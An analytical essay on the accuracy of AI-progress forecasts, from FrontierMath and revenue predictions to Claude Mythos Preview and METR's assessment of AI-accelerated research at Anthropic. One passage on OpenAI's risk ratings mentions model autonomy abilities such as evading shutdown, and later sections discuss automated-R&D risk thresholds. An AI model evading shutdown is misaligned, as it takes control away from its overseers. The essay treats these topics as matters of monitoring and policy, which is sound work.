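FrontierMath is the clearest example of an accurate median that isn't evidence of foresight. Before o3's announcement, the median respondent expected the best score to rise from 2% to only about 10% in thirteen months, about 30 points below the eventual result. OpenAI reported 24% within three weeks of the survey's opening. Respondents who answered after that had a median forecast of about 50%, about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was close to the result because it combined forecasts that were much too low with others that were somewhat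 too high.

Even the early respondents had seen a reasoning model, since o1-preview had been out for eleven weeks when the survey opened. OpenAI had also published o1's much higher scores on AIME. But in a first test on FrontierMath, o1-preview had solved only 1% of the problems, while two non-reasoning models had solved 2%. The survey materials mentioned that o1-preview would likely do better with more attempts, but respondents who relied on past FrontierMath scores still saw no gain to extrapolate.

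Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, answered the survey on 13 December, a week before the o3 announcement. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having expected too much progress on practically every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra underestimated progress on that test, where o3 made its largest leap, but still finished third in the whole survey, so missing this jump did little harm to an otherwise good set of forecasts.

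Answering late helped somewhat. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before o3 and 275 afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, came 41st overall but 8th among those who answered before o3, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him had answered afterwards. If timing had made no difference, about 27 of the 40 would have done so.

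Those who forecast after o3 overestimated the result, but by less than earlier respondents had underestimated it. They started from OpenAI's figure of 24% for o3, but the survey used Epoch AI's own measurements for the final result, and Epoch AI's best recorded score for o3 was 18.7%. The final result of 40.7% was 22 points higher, close to the 26-point gain they expected. Epoch AI's reviewer, who in May 2025 still expected a score clearly above 50%, also blames overreaction to o3's sudden leap.

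After the announcement, extrapolating recent progress from the new level worked quite well, though it overshot slightly. Similarly, forecasters in the Hypermind contest missed by a lot in the first year, but several groups forecast well in the second. In both cases, people corrected their forecasts soon after the jump.

The comparison is limited because different people answered before and after the announcement, and the later group may have differed in other ways. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X, its newsletter and personal networks. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI thinks the respondents may have been more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, so a typical group of AI researchers might have forecast lower scores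 and been less accurate. Still, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Five benchmarks is a small sample, and their scores tend to rise together, so one good guess about the general pace of progress could produce several accurate forecasts. Only a few dozen people explained their answers. Some clearly extended past trends, but others based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed or how much effort developers would put into them. A few RE-Bench forecasts exceeded the maximum score implied by the survey's own materials. The medians may therefore have been accurate as much because errors cancelled out as because forecasters shared a method.

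### Revenue and biological risk

Respondents did worse on questions about the effects of AI. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

Again, the starting point was out of date. The survey put total revenue at $4.7 billion, partly based on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, while Epoch AI now estimates about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the right starting point, 3.4-fold growth would have given about $22 billion, far below the result. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the result, a much lower share than on any of the benchmarks. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the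 whole year, but few of their explanations suggest this.

Other questions concerned OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65% for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as evading shutdown. Both rose within a few months. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, which Epoch AI also counts as having happened.

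Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving people with basic training enough help to create a known kind of threat. Respondents underestimated that possibility, and GPT-5.2 seems to have reached this level. Giving a 30% chance to a single event that then happens is not a serious forecasting failure, though. The result is also open to dispute, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that this question could no longer be resolved.

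The misses show that a government or company may learn little of what it most needs to know from an accurate benchmark forecast. Respondents foresaw rising risk in the two areas closest to programming and computer use, where they also expected benchmark scores to rise quickly. Their forecasts were less accurate for biology, which none of the survey's five benchmarks covered.

### Who expected the jump

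In June 2024, three months before o1-preview, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known forecast to include something like reasoning models, a long essay arguing that AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner (2024) adds up several sources of progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. "Unhobbling" adds further gains by letting a model use abilities it already has. Past examples include training models to follow instructions, prompting them to reason step by step and giving them tools.

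Aschenbrenner expected one of the further gains to come from what he called the test-time compute overhang. In a passage quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he asks what a model could do if it could use millions of tokens to think. This describes well what reasoning models began to do that autumn, and it agrees with later evidence that much of their ability was latent in the base models. Aschenbrenner could anticipate this gain, which a compute-anchored forecast could not, because he treated unhobbling as a separate source of progress that no pretraining curve contains.

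The forecast was much less specific about timing. Aschenbrenner expected the gains before 2027, and test-time compute was only one of several candidates, along with better long-term memory and tool use. A reader in the summer of 2024 could have concluded that longer thinking would probably become important, but could not have predicted how far AIME scores would rise by the autumn. An open-ended forecast of gains from unhobbling is also hard to prove wrong, since almost any sudden improvement from a new method would fit it.

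Others had seen parts of the argument earlier. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) found that scores rose very slowly with model size and concluded that, if that continued, substantial progress would take better algorithms, but it didn't say which ones or when they would arrive. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025), the writer Gwern Branwen pointed to a 2021 paper by Andy Jones on how game-playing programs can trade training for search. He also mentioned a favourite point of OpenAI's Noam Brown, that even a short but effective search can let a model match one that is hundreds or thousands of times larger. Anyone who knew this work had good reason to expect a large gain if somebody made search work for language models, but no way of knowing from it when that would happen.

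Even after o3, Gwern wasn't sure that the fast progress would last. In a comment, Gwern allowed that the new training might produce only a one-time jump in capability, and the evidence available in January 2025 could not rule that out.

Some people correctly expected another surprise soon but mistakenly thought it would come from larger training runs. In a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, written with the journalist Kelsey Piper, Cotra warned that experts would soon be surprised again because they were underestimating how much developers would spend on training. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters had predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025 and thought this growth in spending would probably bring the next big leap.

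Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved only slightly when the reasoning models arrived. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that the forecast date moved about a year earlier on Metaculus, to mid-2031, and from 2030 to 2029 on the prediction market Manifold. The post suggests that forecasters may already have allowed for gains from longer thinking. That is possible, but the Metaculus date had been moving between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so a one-year shift was not unusual. Forecasters could also have been surprised by o3 and still have thought that the remaining obstacles to AGI were unchanged. The low FrontierMath forecasts from December 2024 are more direct evidence that most people had not allowed for a gain of this size so soon.

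None of these public statements gave both a date and a score for the jump, and the people best placed to make such a forecast worked at OpenAI.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Once a trend has visibly broken, forecasters have to choose whether to extend the old trend or the new one. Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026, published on 14 January, show how much that choice matters. The median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at 4 hours and 49 minutes.

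Cotra started from the trend since 2019. The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the figure to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster. About a month later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

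That revision implies a much faster trend. Going from 4.8 hours to 100 within a year takes 4.4 doublings, or one every 83 days. METR estimated one doubling every 89 days since 2024, which would have given about 83 hours. In January, Cotra could have got most of the way to the revised figure by extending this recent trend instead of the longer-term one.

The new measurement was weak evidence by itself. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached about 6.3 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, which is above the 5.3-hour lower bound of METR's 95% interval for the model. Cotra relied more on what the model could do. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

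Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has held up better. It put the record at 169 by the end of 2026, up from 154, by extending the recent pace of 15.5 points a year. On a straight line between those two scores, the record would have been about 165 in late September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Cotra made both forecasts on the same day, extending the faster trend for the index and mostly the slower one for the other measure, and so far only the index forecast looks right.

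It may never be clear whether the time-horizon forecast was right. METR's tasks soon became too short to measure such horizons reliably, and Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon will still make sense for projects that take people weeks. A team can divide such a project into shorter tasks, so an agent that reliably handles 80 hours of work might make steady progress on much larger projects. If so, progress could outpace even the faster trend.

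## Jumps before and after the reasoning models

The reasoning models are a single case, and any forecasting method can miss once without being systematically wrong. Other jumps in language model capabilities are a better test if we can work out what caused each one and whether someone who knew the amount of compute would have predicted it.

### Transformers and early post-training

The transformer is the clearest earlier case. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, puts its compute-equivalent gain at 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. Josephson and four colleagues also tested smaller improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, which help models of any size, together gave the same benefit as 3.5 times as much compute. Multi-query attention, which reduces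 the memory a model needs, gave no training benefit at that size. It became important only when developers built much larger models, so a forecaster relying on small trials would have dismissed it.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson calls this a fair point but replies that a leading developer's "small" experiment now takes dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. A developer may therefore anticipate a large gain by running its own mid-sized trials, as DeepSeek did before R1-Zero, but outsiders usually can't.

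Josephson's tests left out post-training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) had surveyed it, along with techniques such as better prompting and tool use. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

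Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training, about 10, is well within that range, so the reasoning models were not unusual in how much compute their training method was worth. They probably stood out because one method raised scores on many benchmarks within a few months, while the earlier techniques arrived over several years and often helped with only a few kinds of task. But the survey covered only techniques that had worked well enough to attract attention, so its figures are a poor guide to how much compute the next technique will be worth.

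### A steady rate or a few large steps

Forecasters can allow for better methods in advance if the gains add up to a steady yearly rate. Epoch AI once estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly improvement implies a halving every six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that both figures are misleading. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and its proper tuning, multiply to less than 10, or roughly 30% a year. Amodei's rate would multiply to about 16,000 over seven years.

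Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure progress. Suppose in 2018 developers switch to a design that is N times as efficient as the old one at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. They then spend seven years building larger models without improving the design. Epoch AI's method would record a further tenfold gain in efficiency over that period, or nearly 40% a year. A curve fitted to transformers already contains this gain in its slope, so a forecaster who also adds a yearly allowance for efficiency gains counts it twice.

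Engineering work can cause a similar error. If a company buys more chips, its software may at first use only 40% of their capacity instead of the usual 60%. Engineers who restore the 60% have made a real improvement, but anyone who counts both a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and all the new chips has counted the same gain twice.

The essay checks its account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73. That 600-fold drop in seven years looks like smooth progress, with the cost halving every nine months. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, engineering by 2.5 and better data by 8. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, and the essay's author admits having no experience training language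 models.

Epoch AI acknowledges that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind its estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten, and it now thinks that most of the progress may have come from better data. Data could well improve steadily even if new learning methods arrive in large steps, because developers can buy or generate more of it every year.

Neither side's yearly figure would have helped much in predicting the reasoning models. The essay puts reinforcement learning and long reasoning in a separate category of changes that matter but don't translate into training efficiency.

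### Claude Mythos Preview

The next jump to attract wide attention came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported its position on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. A later calculation used a line through eight earlier Anthropic models, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line:

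5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months ahead

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error.

A single model can't show whether the pace has changed. Anthropic first estimated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6. With the later break, the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

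The model may not have been ahead of the field. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale and compared it with models from every developer, it was about on trend. Anthropic had previously lagged on that scale, so it may partly have been catching up. Claude Fable 5, released in June, was also only half a point above Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long tasks with tools, which would mean the two indexes partly measure different things.

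The jump is easier to see in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which take advantage of weaknesses in software. Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, so they provide less evidence about how well the model finds weaknesses.

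### A research advance or a larger model

According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic considered the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company had interviewed the staff involved but kept the details secret. Employees had credited the model with large research contributions during its first weeks of internal use, but closer examination did not support those claims.

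The main rival explanation is more pretraining. According to Todd, Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Training a model of five times the size on the same amount of text takes five times the compute. We can roughly check whether that would be enough. If scores rise in line with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute normally grows by a factor of G a year, a lead of 0.43 years requires

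extra effective compute = G^0.43

With Aschenbrenner's estimate of tenfold growth a year, this comes to about 2.7 times the trend. With fourfold growth in training compute and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold growth in efficiency, G is 40 and the requirement rises to about 4.8 times the trend. Compute would ordinarily have grown by a factor of about 1.26 in the two months since Opus 4.6, so a fivefold increase would be about four times the trend, which is more than enough to meet the 2.7 requirement but slightly short of 4.8.

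If this explanation is right, Mythos Preview was a jump of five months over the time trend but was close to what the compute curve predicted. Unlike with o1, someone who knew the planned size of the training run could have used the old curve to make a roughly correct forecast. Only Anthropic could have done this, because it didn't publish the figure. The explanation also implies that the lead is temporary, because a developer that uses much more compute in one run only brings future growth forward unless it can keep increasing compute at the higher rate.

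Opus 4.7 fits the larger-model explanation fairly well. A new training method should have improved Opus 4.7 too, whereas the size of Mythos Preview would not help a cheaper and presumably smaller model. But Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 before it could apply the advance. Both explanations could also be true, because a research advance can make a much larger pretraining run worthwhile.

Todd thinks the most likely explanation for the jump is chance or an unusually large training run. Models could also have started to learn general skills for long tasks, which would make scores on such tasks rise ever faster, or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thinks the productivity effect is too small to explain this jump. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had roughly doubled their productivity, but Todd prefers an outside estimate of 1.6 times even for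 Mythos Preview, and a gain of that size would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided better evidence on whether the faster pace had lasted. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

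METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The calculations behind this conclusion used AECI scores:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
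|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

On the main estimate, one year brought almost two years of progress at the earlier rate. METR suggests that the other figure, 1.4, may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The lower figure is probably more useful for forecasting the whole field. It also fits better with Epoch AI's public index, on which GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about on the trend since late 2024.

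The evidence for a lasting change of pace comes largely from models that outsiders can't test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in pace. That explanation no longer fits once the recent internal models are included, which also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

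METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts somewhat against the idea that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model, but doesn't rule it out, because a company whose compute grows steadily can save it for one unusually large run, and its best score will then jump.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the pace without AI assistance would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

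Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to check the causes. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

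METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and declined its offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny reports other reasons for caution that METR itself gave: the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, the best models score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, and METR could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

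### How much AI assistance would explain it

A doubling of overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of methods, and researchers improve only the methods. Let the logarithm of training compute grow by c a year and that of efficiency by a. For their sum to grow twice as fast while c stays the same, efficiency has to grow by 2a + c, which is faster than before by a factor of

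2 + c/a

This factor is 3 if compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as efficiency. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally, making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that sustaining the pace now takes about 10 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to her guess, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

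Other estimates differ widely. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would double when AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. In April, Anthropic had surveyed its staff, who typically put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 4 times, and judged that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. A productivity gain of 10 times would therefore be far more than enough by METR's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's.

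Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit. The argument uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that to METR's 80% would leave about 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because experiments use a separate part of a company's compute. The objection concerns the cause of the acceleration, not its size, but it affects forecasts because if the faster pace depends on rapid growth in research compute, it could slow when that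 growth does.

### A policy threshold based on pace

Anthropic's safety policy now includes a threshold based directly on such acceleration. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automated research must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

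Unlike the older compute triggers, a pace-based threshold can capture progress from methods whose gains nobody has yet expressed as an equivalent amount of compute. But the reasoning models would not have met it. When these models arrived, progress on Epoch AI's index became about 1.9 times as fast, just short of the threshold, and human researchers were mainly responsible for the speed-up.

It is hard to decide when the company has crossed the threshold. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR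 agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition, while Cotra argued from METR's assessment that it already had.

The threshold is near the middle of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmark evidence can't show whether progress has crossed it. A faster pace would also take time to detect. If progress doubled from 13.6 points a year, a model released a month later would be only about 1.1 points above the old trend line, hardly more than Opus 4.7 was. The rule also counts a pace that Anthropic expects, so the company could act before the scores are conclusive, but outsiders would then have to rely on its private forecasts.

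### How the cases compare

| Case | Size | Likely cause | Breadth | Would an existing compute curve have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10 to 50 times the compute, at large scale | New network design | Language modelling in general | No |
| Post-training and prompting techniques before 2024 | Mostly more than 5 times the compute | Better use of existing models | Varied by technique | No |
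| Reasoning models | About 10 times the compute, with a range of 1 to 100 | Reinforcement learning and longer answers | Mainly mathematics, science and coding | No |
| Mythos Preview | About 5 months ahead of Anthropic's trend | Research advance, larger pretraining or both | Clearest in coding and computer security | Yes, if the cause was larger pretraining |
| Anthropic's progress since October 2025 | About 1.9 times the earlier pace | AI assistance, perhaps with more research compute | Well-specified tasks | No, unless its efficiency allowance rose |

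Mythos Preview was probably the smallest of the one-off jumps. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, its lead was equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 2.7, compared with about 10 for the reasoning models. A surprising score like this one is not enough to count against compute-based forecasting. Until Anthropic says how much compute it used, we can't tell whether the model did better than predicted for its compute or only better than predicted for its release date.

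The transformer, the early post-training techniques and the reasoning models are firmer evidence. In each case, developers got more capability from a given amount of pretraining compute, so the old curve's forecast was too low. But these cases are in the table because they were large, so we can't use them to estimate how often a compute curve fails. A good pretraining curve could have predicted GPT-4.5's scores fairly accurately, but that attracted far less attention than the jumps did.

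Anthropic's acceleration poses a different problem from a new training method, which can change scores within months, before forecasters have any data on it. If AI assistance speeds up research gradually, forecasters can raise the efficiency allowance with each new model. A forecast that kept the old allowance would have been about eleven months behind after the first year. A forecaster who updated it halfway through that year would have been about five months behind at that point and could have avoided most of the later error, but only with access to Anthropic's internal scores.
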